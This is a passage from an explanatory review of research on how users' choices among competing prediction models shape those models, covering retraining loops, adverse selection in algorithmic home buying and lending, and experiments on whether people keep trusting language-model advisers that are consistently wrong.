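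In these simulations, users respond to a model's current prediction, not its record. Ginart and colleagues also simulated users who remember how good each recommender's past suggestions were, and who balance returning to the best one against trying the others. After 200,000 rounds, these recommenders had also become worse for the general population than recommenders that received random users.

The size of the starting sample probably matters a good deal. Ginart and colleagues prove that competing models can have a higher average error than a single model, but the increase they can guarantee shrinks as the starting samples grow. It shrinks very quickly for nearest-neighbor models, which copy the answer of the most similar past example, and much more slowly for linear regression. If users always pick the best model, the average error of k competing linear regressions can be at least 2k/(k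 + 1) times that of a single one, which is a third higher for two models and nearly double for many.

### Why users can do best with an intermediate number of models

The accuracy users get from the models they pick can rise and then fall as the number of models grows. With nearest-neighbor models on the Postures dataset, it peaked at 16 models. More models give users more chances to find a correct one, but the total amount of data is fixed, so each model learns from less of it.

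Suppose one model trained on all the data is right 90% of the time, and two models trained on half the data each are right 85% of the time. With very many models, each has little data beyond its starting sample and is right 55% of the time. Suppose also that the models' errors are independent and that users favor a correct model by 4 to 1.

- One model gives users an accuracy of 90%.
- With two models, both are right 72.25% of the time and exactly one is right 25.5% of the time. Users pick the right one in four fifths of those cases, so their accuracy is 92.7%.
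- With a great many models, users' accuracy is 83%, since four-to-one odds can't make up for such weak models.

In this setting, two models beat one if users favor a correct model by more than about 2.3 to 1, but a very large number of weak models beats one only if the odds exceed about 7.4 to 1. Between those odds, the best number of models is finite but greater than one. Ginart and colleagues prove that such a range exists if the starting models are weak, extra data brings diminishing returns, and the models' errors are not too similar.

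### Stable divisions of users

Dean and colleagues study a similar loop without the limit on data. Each group divides its use among several models and shifts toward those with lower risk for it, while each developer adjusts its model to lower the average loss of its current users. The theory follows one quantity, the total risk, which is the average loss of all users on the models they use:

**total risk = sum over all groups and models of (group's share of the population) × (share of the group's use that goes to the model) × (model's risk for the group)**

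When people move to a model that is better for them, total risk falls. It also falls when a developer retrains, because the average loss of that model's users falls and everyone else's stays the same. Total risk therefore keeps falling until no small change would lower it further.

Suppose there are three groups of equal size whose correct answers are 0, 1 and 4, and two models that each give everyone the same number, with squared loss as before. If the models start at 1 and 2, the groups at 0 and 1 choose the first model and the group at 4 chooses the second. The total risk is then 1.67. Retraining moves the models to 0.5 and 4, the averages of their users, and total risk falls to 0.17. No group would now gain by switching, so the process stops.

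In this outcome every group uses a single model, and Dean and colleagues prove that nearly all stable outcomes have this form. If a group splits its use between two models, a slight shift toward one gives the group more weight in that model's next retraining, which makes the model better for the group and attracts more of its members. The only exception is a group for which both models are equally good and already ideal, and a tiny change in the group's needs would upset that balance. Conversely, a division with one model per group is stable if every group strictly prefers its own model and each developer has a unique best model for its users. Under mild assumptions, the division with the lowest total risk is also stable.

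These results assume that people eventually move all their use to the best model available. The results do not cover a group that always keeps 20% of its use with one service, regardless of that service's accuracy.

A stable division can have a higher total risk than another stable division. Suppose the groups at 0, 1 and 4 make up 45%, 45% and 10% of the population. The division described above is still stable, with a total risk of 0.23. In another stable division, the first model serves only the group at 0 and the second serves the groups at 1 and 4. The second model then sits at 1.55, because the group at 1 is much larger than the group at 4. The small group has a loss of 6.0 and no better model to go to, and total risk is 0.74. The models' starting positions determine which division they reach. Finding the best division is equivalent to k-means clustering, the task of grouping points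 around a given number of centers, which is NP-hard in general. Developers who each retrain for their own users are not guaranteed to find it.

More models make bad outcomes less likely in this theory. In one simulation, Dean and colleagues started with 2 models and 50 groups and repeatedly split a random model into two copies, each with half its users. The copies soon diverged, and total risk fell as models were added, although some groups became worse off. Ginart and colleagues found that too many models can hurt users. The results differ because Dean and colleagues assume that every developer knows the exact risk for its users, even when it has few users and therefore little data.

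Another simulation used census data from California. Six racial groups, ranging from 1.2% to 61% of the population, divided their use among three models that predicted commuting time. Each group began by splitting its use almost equally among the models and ended up using just one. Total risk fell throughout, but the risk for individual groups sometimes rose along the way.

### Users' losses and full-population losses

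In the example with three equal groups, the best single model would sit at 1.67 and give users an average loss of 2.89. The two models at 0.5 and 4 reduce that loss to 0.17. Competition has worked very well by total risk, the measure that Dean and colleagues use.

Yet each of the two models is worse over the full population than the single one. The model at 0.5 has a full-population loss of 4.25 because it is far off for the group at 4, and the model at 4 has a loss of 8.33. Neither developer would see this in its own data, where the observed losses are 0.25 and 0.

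Users' average loss is the better measure if people can easily reach the model that suits them. Full-population loss matters more if a school or an employer picks one model for everybody, or if a service closes. If the model at 4 shut down, its users would have to move to the model at 0.5, where their loss would at first be 12.25. Developers can also use full-population loss to see how well their model would serve the people they hope to attract.

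People who choose at random bring the two measures closer together. In *Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose* (Su and Dean, 2024), users arrive one at a time. Each user picks a model at random with a fixed probability and otherwise picks the best model for them. The chosen model then takes a small step toward fitting that user. Su and Dean prove that the models converge to a point where small adjustments no longer lower the average loss users experience, including when they choose at random.

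Suppose 20% of choices in the three-group example are random. Each model then receives some users from every group, and the models settle closer together, at 0.68 and 3.36. Their full-population losses fall to 3.85 and 5.77. But users' average loss rises from 0.17 to 1.22, because some people pick the model that is less accurate for them and both models have moved away from their regular users.

### Loyal users and overspecialized models

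People may also keep choosing the same service for reasons other than accuracy, as in the experiment where political identity predicted whether participants picked Grok or Claude. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026), every person has a preferred service. They use it with probability τ, regardless of its accuracy, and otherwise use the model with the lowest loss for them. These loyal choices keep bringing each model the same kind of people, whereas random choices bring it a sample of everyone.

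The models still converge. Narang and colleagues add up each model's loss on the users it receives, and show that each small update lowers this sum on average, even though the update also changes who uses the model. The people who switch after a very small update are those for whom two models were almost equally good, so their switching hardly affects the sum. The sum leaves out how each model would perform for people who use another one, so the models can converge to a point where that performance is terrible.

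Narang and colleagues prove that if τ is at least one half, a model's full-population loss can end up arbitrarily high even though a good single model exists. Their proof uses two groups of very different sizes. For example, suppose the right prediction is 9x for 1% of people and −x for the other 99%, where x is a feature with mean 0 and variance 1. Each model is a single slope, and its loss for a group is the squared difference between its slope and the group's. Each group prefers a different service.

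If more than half of each group is loyal, each model serves a larger share of its own group than the other model does. Each model therefore fits its own group better than the other model does, and the people who choose by accuracy join the loyal users. A tie is possible when exactly half of each group is loyal, and the proof does not rule it out. The slopes end up at 9 and −1. The first model's loss on the full population is 99, compared with 0.99 for the best single model. Making the small group smaller and its slope steeper can raise the ratio between these losses without limit.

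This result is less alarming than it sounds, because no user has any loss, which is the best possible outcome by total risk. The model with a loss of 99 serves only 1% of people, and the other model has a full-population loss of 1, almost the same as the best single model's. Still, the theorem shows that a developer can observe perfect accuracy from a model that would fail nearly everyone who doesn't use it.

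The proof needs the final state to be unique, and the threshold of one half ensures this. With fewer loyal users, the models may reach different final states depending on where they start. In simulations with τ = 0.3, Narang and colleagues still found models that performed much worse over the full population than a model trained on everyone's data.

### Training on rivals' predictions

A developer with no data on other services' users can still find out what rival models predict for them. Narang and colleagues propose that the developer gather inputs from the full population, without the correct answers, and get predictions from one or more rival models, using the median if there are several. The developer then treats these predictions as correct answers and trains on them along with the data from its own users. A weight, p, sets how much the rivals' predictions count.

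Some developers already train on other models' output, and Narang and colleagues give the examples of Alpaca and Vicuna, language models trained on text generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Whether this improves accuracy on the full population depends on how good the other models' answers are, and Narang and colleagues identify four cases where they are good enough.

| Whom the developer asks | What it must know | What must be true of the rivals |
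|---|---|---|
| All models | Nothing | More than half are close to the best single model |
| One market leader | Which model leads | The leader is accurate over the full population |
| A selected set of models | Which models to select | More than half of the set are close to the best single model |
| The service each person prefers | Everyone's preferred service | Each model fits the people who prefer it |

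The first three cases need rivals that work well for everyone, and competition may make such rivals rare. If three of five services specialize in younger people's tastes, the median prediction for an older person will probably be wrong. The fourth case works even if every rival is overspecialized, because the developer queries each model only about people for whom it is accurate.

A simple model may have to become less accurate for its own users to improve for others. In the three-group example, if the developer of the model at 4 queries each group's usual model and sets p to 1, the model trains on answers of 0.5 for the first two groups and 4 for its own, and moves to 2.25. Its full-population loss falls from 8.33 to 3.23, but the loss of its own users rises from 0 to 3.06, which raises the average loss over all users from 0.17 to 1.19. A more flexible model that could tell the groups apart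 would avoid this conflict by learning 0.5 for the others and keeping 4 for its own users.

The theoretical guarantee has the same limitation. For squared loss in the fourth case, with p = 1 and enough borrowed answers, the model's full-population loss is at most 14 times that of the best single model. This bound is useful if one model can serve everyone almost perfectly, but in the three-group example it allows a loss of about 40, far above the model's initial loss of 8.33.

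Narang and colleagues tested the method on film ratings from MovieLens, employment status in census data from Alabama, and the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Five models competed on each of the first two datasets and nine on the Amazon reviews. In each market, one developer trained its model partly on rivals' predictions, which it got by querying the service each person preferred, with τ set to 0.7. On the census data, its model's accuracy on the full population rose from about 60% to about 78%, roughly one point below a model trained on everyone's data. On MovieLens, its squared error fell from about 6.2 to 3.5. The method also helped on the Amazon reviews, and on all three datasets it still helped when the developer sent a moderate share of its queries to a random rival.

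It also needed few borrowed answers. On the census data, accuracy was about 68% with 5 of them and 78% with 50. However, the inputs for these answers came from the full population, and a developer may find such inputs hard to get. Anyone can write text prompts or collect them from public websites, but the developer of a speech recognizer would need recordings of the speakers who have left before rivals' models could transcribe them.

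The preferences in these tests were artificial. For the census and film data, Narang and colleagues sorted people into clusters with similar features and gave each cluster a favorite service. For the Amazon data, they based preferences on product categories. Each service's loyal users therefore differed systematically from everyone else. If real loyalties depend less on the features that matter for prediction, each developer will already have a more representative sample and less to gain from its rivals.

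The developer in these tests also queried its rivals' models only once, before training began. Narang and colleagues warn that repeatedly learning from one another's changing models could be unstable, but they leave open what would happen.

### When better predictors leave users worse off

The developers described so far fit their models to the data they have. In *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023) assume instead that each provider chooses the predictor that will win it the most users. They show that when all providers get better information, users can end up with worse predictions.

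In their example, three providers make a yes-or-no prediction for each user. The correct answer is yes for 60% of users and no for 40%. At first the providers cannot tell users apart, so the best single predictor says yes to everyone and is wrong 40% of the time. If all three providers did this, each would win a third of the users. One provider could instead say no to everyone and win the 40% whom the others get wrong, so one does. Every user can now find a provider that predicts correctly for them, and if they all do, the error rate they experience is zero.

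Now the providers learn to distinguish two types of user, each half of the population. The correct answer is yes for 40% of the first type and 80% of the second. The best single predictor's error rate falls to 30%. For the first type, the providers still disagree, so every user finds a correct prediction. For the second type, a provider that said no would win only 20% of users, less than the third it gets by saying yes. All three therefore say yes, and the 20% whose answer is no can't find a correct prediction. They are 10% of the whole population, so users' error rate rises from zero to 10%.

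With m equally well-regarded providers and two possible answers, a provider gives the answer that suits a minority within a type of input only if that minority's share exceeds 1/m. Better information sorts people into more uniform types, which can push minorities below this threshold. Adding providers lowers the threshold. With two equal providers the threshold is 1/2, which no minority can exceed, so both always give the majority's answer and better information always helps.

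The result depends heavily on users knowing which provider is right for them. If all users chose at random, their error rate would fall from 47% to 33% when the providers' information improved. If some users know and the rest choose at random, the improvement does harm only when more than about 57% know. People can quickly judge music they are choosing, but they often cannot tell whether a model has answered a factual question correctly.

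Jagadeesan and colleagues also ran simulations with small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Competing providers trained simple classifiers on features from five pretrained image networks of different quality. Better features lowered the error of a single classifier but could raise the error users experienced when providers competed. In the theoretical analysis of two providers with unequal reputations, this increase appeared in only one of the three settings examined.

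In this theory, better technology makes models more alike and retraining on self-selected users makes them less alike, and both effects can occur in the same market. If the right answer is easy to predict from the input, a flexible model can learn it for everyone, so specialization helps little. If users with similar inputs need different answers, one model cannot suit them all, and users benefit from a choice of different models.

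### Users who want a favorable answer

Some users, such as loan applicants, care less about accuracy than about getting a favorable answer. *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (Shekhtman and Dean, 2024) studies a market where people use the services that classify them positively and leave if none does. Each service learns the correct answer only for the people who use it.

Their simplest example has two services and five users, which can stand for two lenders and five loan applicants. Two applicants are good borrowers with both a high income and a clean record. Of the three bad borrowers, one has only the high income, one has only the clean record, and one has neither. The first lender approves anyone with a high income, and the second approves anyone with a clean record. The good borrowers divide their loans equally between the lenders, the bad borrower with a high income goes to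 the first, and the bad borrower with a clean record goes to the second.

If each lender retrains only on its latest customers, the first finds that its bad borrower lacked a clean record, so it starts to require a clean record and ignores income. The second lender makes the opposite change. The two bad borrowers then swap lenders, and the cycle repeats forever.

Here self-selection makes observed accuracy too low. The first lender's original rule is right about four of the five applicants, so its accuracy on the full population is 80%. But half of its loans go to the bad borrower, so its observed accuracy is 50%.

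Keeping old data breaks the cycle. After two rounds, each lender has data on both bad borrowers, so it requires a high income as well as a clean record. Shekhtman and Dean prove that if services give past data any weight, then after a finite number of rounds they stop making errors on their users, and everyone who should get a negative answer has left. This happens because each error adds a new person to some service's records, and the number of people is finite. In a simulation with genuine and forged banknotes, five services settled after four rounds when they kept old data. Without old data, two of them continued to exchange forgeries.

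The proof assumes that some rule classifies everyone correctly and that people's features never change. Shekhtman and Dean had to remove misclassified cases from a bank-fraud dataset to meet the first condition. In ordinary lending, some applicants repay while others with identical applications do not, so even a lender with a perfect memory will make errors, and some applicants will benefit from them.

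## Theory of applicants and sellers who respond to a model's errors

The loan applicants in Shekhtman and Dean's example know which lender will approve them. Job candidates usually have to decide whether to apply without knowing how a screening model will classify them, so they rely on its record with people like themselves. Home sellers may be better informed, because an owner can have information about the house that the pricing model lacks. In both cases, the kind of errors a model makes affects who applies or sells, and its overall accuracy does not distinguish between kinds of error.

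### Precision as a signal to applicants

*Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) studies a firm that screens job candidates with a classifier. Candidates who pass go through a trial period, which reveals for certain whether they are qualified, and the firm hires those who are. The job is worth 1 to a candidate, and the trial costs the candidate c, between 0 and 1.

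Candidates don't know whether they are qualified or whether they will pass the screening. They do know the classifier's precision for their group, which is the share of accepted candidates in that group who turned out to be qualified. The firm publishes this figure, perhaps because a regulator requires it. A group can be any category the firm reports separately, such as an occupation.

A candidate who fails the screening gains nothing and pays nothing. One who passes pays c and gets the job with a probability equal to the precision. The expected gain from applying is therefore

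**probability of passing × (precision − c)**

The probability of passing changes the size of this gain but not whether it is positive, so candidates apply if precision is at least as high as the cost.

Suppose there are 100 candidates, 40 of them qualified, and the trial costs 0.7. One classifier wrongly accepts 20 people and another wrongly rejects 20.

| | 20 false acceptances | 20 false rejections |
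|---|---|---|
| Qualified people accepted | 40 | 20 |
| Unqualified people accepted | 20 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Expected gain from applying | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| **Candidates who apply** | **None** | **All 100** |

A developer who compared the two classifiers on past candidates would find them equally accurate, but the first would leave the firm with no applicants. With these numbers, everyone applies if a classifier makes 17 errors or fewer, and nobody applies if it makes more than 40. Between those limits, the outcome depends on the kind of error.

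Higher precision does not always make candidates better off. If the trial cost only 0.3, everyone would apply under either classifier, but the expected gain would be 0.22 under the first and 0.14 under the second, because the second turns away half of the qualified people. The rule also assumes that applying is free. At the original trial cost, if each application cost 0.07, nobody would apply under the second classifier either, because it accepts too few applicants for the expected gain to cover that 0.07.

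### How a firm can choose its applicants

A firm that understands this rule can decide which groups apply. Suppose there are two groups like the one above. The best classifier for group A makes 10 errors per 100 candidates, and the best one for group B makes 16. With these classifiers, everyone applies and accuracy is 87%. If the firm instead accepts every candidate in group B, precision for that group falls to 0.4, the share of its members who are qualified. That is below the cost of 0.7, so group B stops applying. Observed accuracy rises to 90%, while accuracy over all candidates falls to 65%.

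Horowitz and colleagues prove that this is the best strategy for a firm that cares only about accuracy on its applicants and can adjust its classifier separately for each group. If every group's share of qualified people is below the cost of applying, the optimal classifier attracts only the group it can classify most accurately, because adding any other group would lower its average accuracy. A group whose qualified share exceeds the cost is harder to exclude, because the classifier's precision on that group stays high enough for its members to apply even when the firm accepts everyone.

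A firm that can only move the pass mark has less control. Raising the mark usually raises precision in every group, so groups begin to apply one after another, and the underlying scores determine the order.

The result assumes that the firm never runs short of applicants. Horowitz and colleagues say their analysis mostly fits markets with few places and many candidates, such as academic jobs. An employer with many vacancies would lose more from an empty applicant pool than it gained in accuracy.

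One proposed limit on the firm's power is an independence constraint, also called statistical parity, which requires equal acceptance rates across groups. The constraint has to cover all potential candidates. If it covered only applicants, the firm could meet it by discouraging some groups from applying. An audit of applicants can likewise find a classifier fair only because some groups never applied.

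Under this constraint, they argue, precision for a group is

**overall precision × (qualified share of the group / qualified share of all candidates)**

The firm can then raise or lower precision only for all groups together, and a group with a larger share of qualified people applies whenever a group with a smaller share does. Suppose 50% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified, and the firm accepts 40 out of 100 people from each. If it accepts 60% of the qualified people in both groups, precision is 0.75 for A and 0.60 for B. If applying costs 0.7, only A applies, because only its precision exceeds the cost. Under the constraint, the firm cannot attract B while excluding A, but it can still exclude B.

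The proof of this result assumes that the classifier accepts the same share of qualified people in each group, as well as the same share of each group overall. Equal overall acceptance rates do not guarantee equal rates among the qualified. If 26 of the 40 people accepted from A are qualified and 32 of the 40 from B are, precision is 0.65 for A and 0.80 for B. The firm still accepts 40% of each group, but now only B applies. To guarantee the ordering, a regulator would have to check both rates.

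When the ordering holds, a regulator can help a group by subsidizing its trial costs. In the first version of the example, a subsidy of 0.1 would lower group B's cost to 0.6, and its members would apply. The firm might respond by lowering precision for everyone to keep B out. With well-behaved scores, a subsidy of 0.3 would prevent that, because B's cost would then be no higher than its qualified share.

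### Training on predicted applicants

Ordinary training weights every past candidate equally, including those who would not apply under the new classifier. Horowitz and colleagues instead weight each candidate by whether that person would apply. Because the weights and the classifier depend on each other, the method has to update them together.

Under the exact rule, a whole group's weight jumps from 0 to 1 when precision reaches the cost. Standard training makes many small adjustments and cannot use such a jump, so the method replaces it with a smooth curve:

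**odds of applying = (odds of precision / odds of cost)^τ**

The odds of a number p are p/(1 − p), and a larger τ makes the curve steeper. With a cost of 0.7 and τ = 5, a precision of 0.67 gives a weight of about 0.32, a precision of 0.70 gives 0.5, and a precision of 0.75 gives 0.78. The method uses these weights to take a weighted average of the examples' losses. Precision also has to change smoothly, so the method computes it from predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions and corrects the result, which tends to be too low. A further penalty discourages classifiers under which nobody applies.

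Training can lower this weighted loss by improving predictions for the people who apply or by changing who applies. Horowitz and colleagues measured the results on real census income records, grouped by race, and real bank customer records, grouped by occupation. They simulated the applications with the precision rule.

On the census data with a cost of 0.7, ordinary training gave an observed accuracy of 85.2%, and an average of 3.0 of the 4 groups applied. The new method raised observed accuracy to 91.1%, but an average of 1.1 groups applied. On the bank data with a cost of 0.8, nobody applied under ordinary training, while the new method attracted an average of 1.1 of the 10 groups and had an observed accuracy of 88.7%. Generally, the higher the firm's accuracy, the fewer qualified people applied.

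The independence constraint did not solve that problem. On the census data at a cost of 0.7, groups' precision followed their qualified shares much more closely than before, but an average of only 0.6 groups applied, so in some of the ten random splits of the data no one did. Simply removing race from the classifier's inputs left an average of 2.5 groups applying, with an observed accuracy of 86.0%.

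All these results assume that candidates learn nothing about their own chances beyond the published figure. If candidates knew whether they were qualified, the classifier with 20 false acceptances would work perfectly. All 40 qualified candidates would pass it and gain 0.3 each, and the other 60 would stay away because they would be sure to fail the trial and could only lose by applying. Private knowledge helps the firm here because falsely accepted applicants lose by taking the trial, whereas in a sale the seller profits from an error in their favor.

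### Errors that attract sellers

Suppose a company buys homes at prices set by a model whose errors are spread evenly between −10% and +10% of a home's value. Owners know what their homes are worth and sell only if the offer is higher. The average error over all homes is zero, but the company buys only the half with errors between 0 and +10%, so it overpays by 5% on average.

This is adverse selection, and replacing accuracy with the pricing error in the covariance identity gives the same 5 points. Adverse selection arises only from errors that owners can recognize. If half of owners know their home's value and the rest accept any offer, the average overpayment falls to 1.7%. If no owner has information beyond what the model uses, adverse selection disappears.

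A test on randomly chosen homes doesn't detect the problem because nobody in the test decides whether to accept an offer. It would correctly measure an average error of zero and an average absolute error of 5%. The average absolute error is also 5% among the homes the company buys, so if the company tracked only the size of its errors, it would see nothing unusual even in its own purchases.

Greater accuracy helps because it leaves owners with smaller errors to exploit. If errors range only from −2% to +2%, the average overpayment is 1%. Lowering every offer is a worse remedy because it also reduces the number of homes the company buys. Suppose the company learns from resales that it overpaid by 5% on average and subtracts 5 points from all its offers. Only owners whose homes the model overvalues by more than 5% will then sell. The company still overpays by 2.5% on average, and it buys a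 quarter of the homes instead of half. Each further correction of this kind halves both the overpayment and the number of homes bought, until the company buys almost none.

Such a company can survive if owners will accept a lower price for a quick sale. Suppose they accept up to 8% less than their home's value, and the company offers 4% less than its valuation.

| Model's errors | Discount owners accept | Share of homes bought | Average price paid |
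|---|---|---|---|
| −10% to +10% | 8% | 70% | 1.0% below value |
| −5% to +5% | 8% | 90% | 3.5% below value |
| −10% to +10% | 3% | 45% | 1.5% above value |

The last row could describe a market where ordinary sales have become so fast that owners have little reason to accept a discount. The model is no less accurate than in the first row, but the company now loses money on its purchases, even before counting other costs.

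### Evidence from algorithmic home buyers

Companies known as iBuyers, such as Opendoor and Offerpad, use automated valuations to make cash offers within hours, then resell the homes. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, examined home sales from 2013 to 2018 in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and a county near Atlanta, including more than 6,000 iBuyer purchases and sales.

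On average, the companies paid 3.6% less than other buyers did for similar homes in the same zip code and quarter, and sold for 1.6% more than other sellers. They resold homes for about 5% more than they had paid, before operating costs. Sellers apparently accepted the lower price to avoid listing their homes, which took about 90 days on average to lead to a sale.

The homes might also have been cheap because of defects missing from the data. Buchak and colleagues answer that such homes should also have resold cheaply, especially since iBuyers held them only briefly and rarely advertised renovations. Hidden defects are therefore unlikely to explain the whole discount. They can't be ruled out for some homes, though, because iBuyers also listed at higher prices than ordinary sellers and could wait for a buyer, which may have offset the effect of some defects on resale prices.

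Better evidence of adverse selection comes from comparing easy-to-price homes with hard-to-price ones. Buchak and colleagues fitted a simple pricing formula to sales from 2006 to 2012, before iBuyers existed, and used its errors to predict which homes an algorithm would misprice in later years. Homes on large lots, for example, were harder to price. iBuyers bought almost none of the hardest-to-price quarter of homes, even in areas where they were active. When they did buy hard-to-price homes, their returns were lower relative to other owners of similar homes, and they held the homes for longer.

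Adverse selection would explain the lower returns on hard-to-price homes, but these homes may also be hard to sell, and an empty house costs money every month. Slow sales are a less convincing explanation because the gap in returns remained after the researchers allowed for how quickly each home was likely to sell. iBuyers chose which homes to bid on, so the comparison is still not an experiment.

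To estimate how much valuation errors matter, the researchers built a model of the housing market and fitted it to the 2018 data. If iBuyers could not distinguish homes with hidden problems from sound ones, their market share in the model would fall from about 5% to just above 1%. They can't take their time inspecting every home, because their share in the model would fall to almost nothing if they took 90 days to complete a purchase. In a later version, Buchak and colleagues suggest that dealers are more common in the car trade partly because cars are more alike than homes and easier to price.

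The model also predicts that when ordinary listings sell in about 30 days, owners of sound homes have little reason to accept an iBuyer's discount, so about 80% of the homes that iBuyers buy after a favorable valuation have hidden problems. In June 2021, the typical listing found a buyer within 30 days in about 67% of US metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier. Zillow, then one of the main iBuyers, kept expanding but left the business that November after losing nearly $900 million, according to Columbia Business School.

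Buchak and colleagues decline to say why Zillow chose to expand. Zillow's losses alone do not establish adverse selection, because a company that misjudged the direction of overall prices would also lose money, even if owners did not know whether its offers were too high.

The data include completed sales but not the companies' valuations or the offers that owners refused, so they are not enough to separate these explanations. The measure of how hard a home is to price also comes from the researchers' formula, not from an iBuyer's algorithm. A company with the missing records could compare its valuation errors on the homes it bought with its errors on homes whose owners refused its offer and later sold to someone else. In the first example, where owners know their home's value, the average error would be +5% for the purchases and −5% for the refusals. If the model instead valued every home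 5% too high and owners could not tell, the average error would be +5% for both groups.

### Evidence from lending

A lender faces the same problem when its model underestimates a borrower's risk, because the interest rate then looks attractive to a borrower who knows they are likely to default. Lenders can test for this more cleanly than home buyers can, by varying interest rates at random.

DeFusco, Tang and Yannelis (2021), in *Measuring the Welfare Cost of Asymmetric Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, analyzed such an experiment by a large online lender in China. In early 2018, the lender randomly chose about 11,000 applicants it had already approved and offered half of them its standard terms and the other half borrowing costs about 40% lower. The researchers estimated that a rate 10 percentage points higher reduced the share of applicants who took the loan by 4.3 points and raised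 the share of lending written off by about 1 point.

Even with random assignment, this result has two possible causes. Higher rates may drive away safer borrowers and leave the riskier ones, which is adverse selection. They may also make the same borrowers more likely to default, which is a form of moral hazard. This experiment cannot separate the two effects because each borrower owed the same rate they were offered.

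Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman separated selection from the effect of the rate itself in an experiment with a South African lender. The lender offered borrowers different rates, then charged some of those who accepted a lower rate than they had agreed to. Borrowers who accepted different offers but paid the same rate differed only through selection, while those who accepted the same offer but paid different rates differed only in what they owed. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Identifying Information Asymmetries with a Consumer Credit Field Experiment* (2008), they found strong evidence of moral hazard and weaker evidence of adverse selection. If Chinese borrowers behave similarly, selection may account for only a small part of the extra losses that DeFusco and colleagues measured.

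The overall cost in the Chinese market was also modest. DeFusco and colleagues estimate that the information gap raised the competitive interest rate from about 9% to about 30%, but that most applicants who would borrow at the lower rate would also borrow at the higher one. They put the combined loss to borrowers and lenders at about $7 per applicant, or 0.8% of a typical loan. This figure is an upper bound if moral hazard is present.

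Better-informed competitors can also take the better loans and leave a lender with the worse ones. *Asymmetric Information about Collateral Values* (Stroebel, 2016) studied mortgages on newly built homes, where some lenders belonged to the same company as the builder and knew which homes were well built. These lenders financed the better homes, which reduced foreclosures by up to 40%, while outside lenders charged higher rates to compensate for the poorer collateral left to them. An outside lender's model could therefore perform worse on its own loans than on loans for all new homes, even if no borrower knew anything about construction quality.

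None of these lending studies measures how much selection a more accurate model would remove. The Chinese experiment varied the interest rate and left the credit scoring unchanged. Losses rose more steeply with the interest rate among applicants with low credit scores, but those applicants may differ from others in income and access to other credit as well as in how well the score predicts their behavior. To isolate the effect of model error, a lender would have to use a more accurate scoring model to set rates for randomly chosen applicants, then compare their acceptance and repayment with those of other applicants.

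## Laboratory experiments on whether people act on a model's past accuracy

The retention function maps the risk a group experiences directly to the share of its members who stay. It omits the steps in between, in which people have to notice that an output is wrong, lower their opinion of the model and then use it less. To choose which tasks to use the model for, they also have to work out which inputs it handles badly. Laboratory experiments can test these steps separately, because researchers can fix an assistant's accuracy and assign people to it at random.

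In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion", in which people who see an algorithm err stop trusting it even when it is better than the alternative. In 2019, however, Yin and colleagues found that people relied more on a model when its stated accuracy was higher. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) review this literature in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* and note that the studies mostly used simple advice, such as a yes-or-no cue or a fixed text. A conversational assistant can also defend a wrong answer, which may make the error harder to notice.

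### Whether people notice errors

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, in text conversations of up to five minutes, and could change their answers. The adviser was usually a language model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, GPT-5 in the fourth) instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, that answer was always right, right half the time or never right. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer. Only some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

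The table gives the share of participants who ended the fifth conversation with the language model's answer.

| Experiment | Participants | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 420, of whom 203 had conversations | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | (same sample) | No | 38% | – | 48% |
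| 4 | 386, of whom 140 had a language model as adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

Experiment 3 gives the cleanest comparison because it assigned feedback at random. Participants with feedback relied far more on the assistant that had been right. Those without feedback relied on the assistant that had been wrong four times at least as much as on the other (48% against 38%). That difference is not statistically significant, so it does not show that people preferred the worse assistant, but they clearly did not avoid it. The other 217 participants saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation, and the pattern was similar: 25% against 6% with feedback, and 19% against 16% without.

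The fifth question in Experiment 3 was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant was always wrong about it. The 67% of participants who switched to the answer of an assistant with a perfect record therefore gave up a correct answer. In Experiments 1 and 2, participants were unsure of the fifth question, and about 40% would have switched by chance. This helps explain why 61% of people in Experiment 1 still switched to the answer of an assistant with four known errors.

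In the first two experiments, reliance changed from one conversation to the next only when people had feedback. In Experiment 1, when the assistant disagreed with the participant, the always-right assistant persuaded 80% of people in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. The half-right assistant's success rate fell from 77% to 54%, and the never-right assistant's fell from 56% to 35%. In Experiment 2, success rates did not change systematically for any of the three assistants. Experiment 3 had one exception, in which the always-right assistant's success rate rose from 65% to 100% over the first four conversations without feedback. However, the 100% comes from only 18 conversations, and the rate fell to 38% in the fifth, when the assistant argued against the correct answers people were most sure of.

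Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is mostly lost, not gained. In Experiment 4, the model persuaded 83% of people the first time it disagreed with them. But confirmed successes also seem to increase trust in some cases. When the researchers compared conversations in which the model was equally likely to be right, a perfect record raised its persuasion rate from 74% to 90%. The gap between 67% and 38% in Experiment 3 also suggests that confirmed successes matter to people who start out sure of their own answer, although no preregistered test compared those two figures.

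A good record did not clearly help human advisers. In Experiment 4, 123 people took advice from another participant. Advisers with a perfect record persuaded them 51% of the time, compared with 45% for advisers who had been right half the time, a difference that could be due to chance. When arguing for the truth, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the language model. Their poor explanations may have offset the benefit of being right.

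People without feedback still noticed some errors. When they disagreed with the assistant in the first four conversations of Experiment 3, they ended up accepting 81% of its true answers but only 48% of its false ones. Yet in the fifth conversation they relied on it as much as other participants relied on the assistant that had been right. Someone who rejects an answer and keeps asking is still a user, so noticing individual errors need not lower the use rate s.

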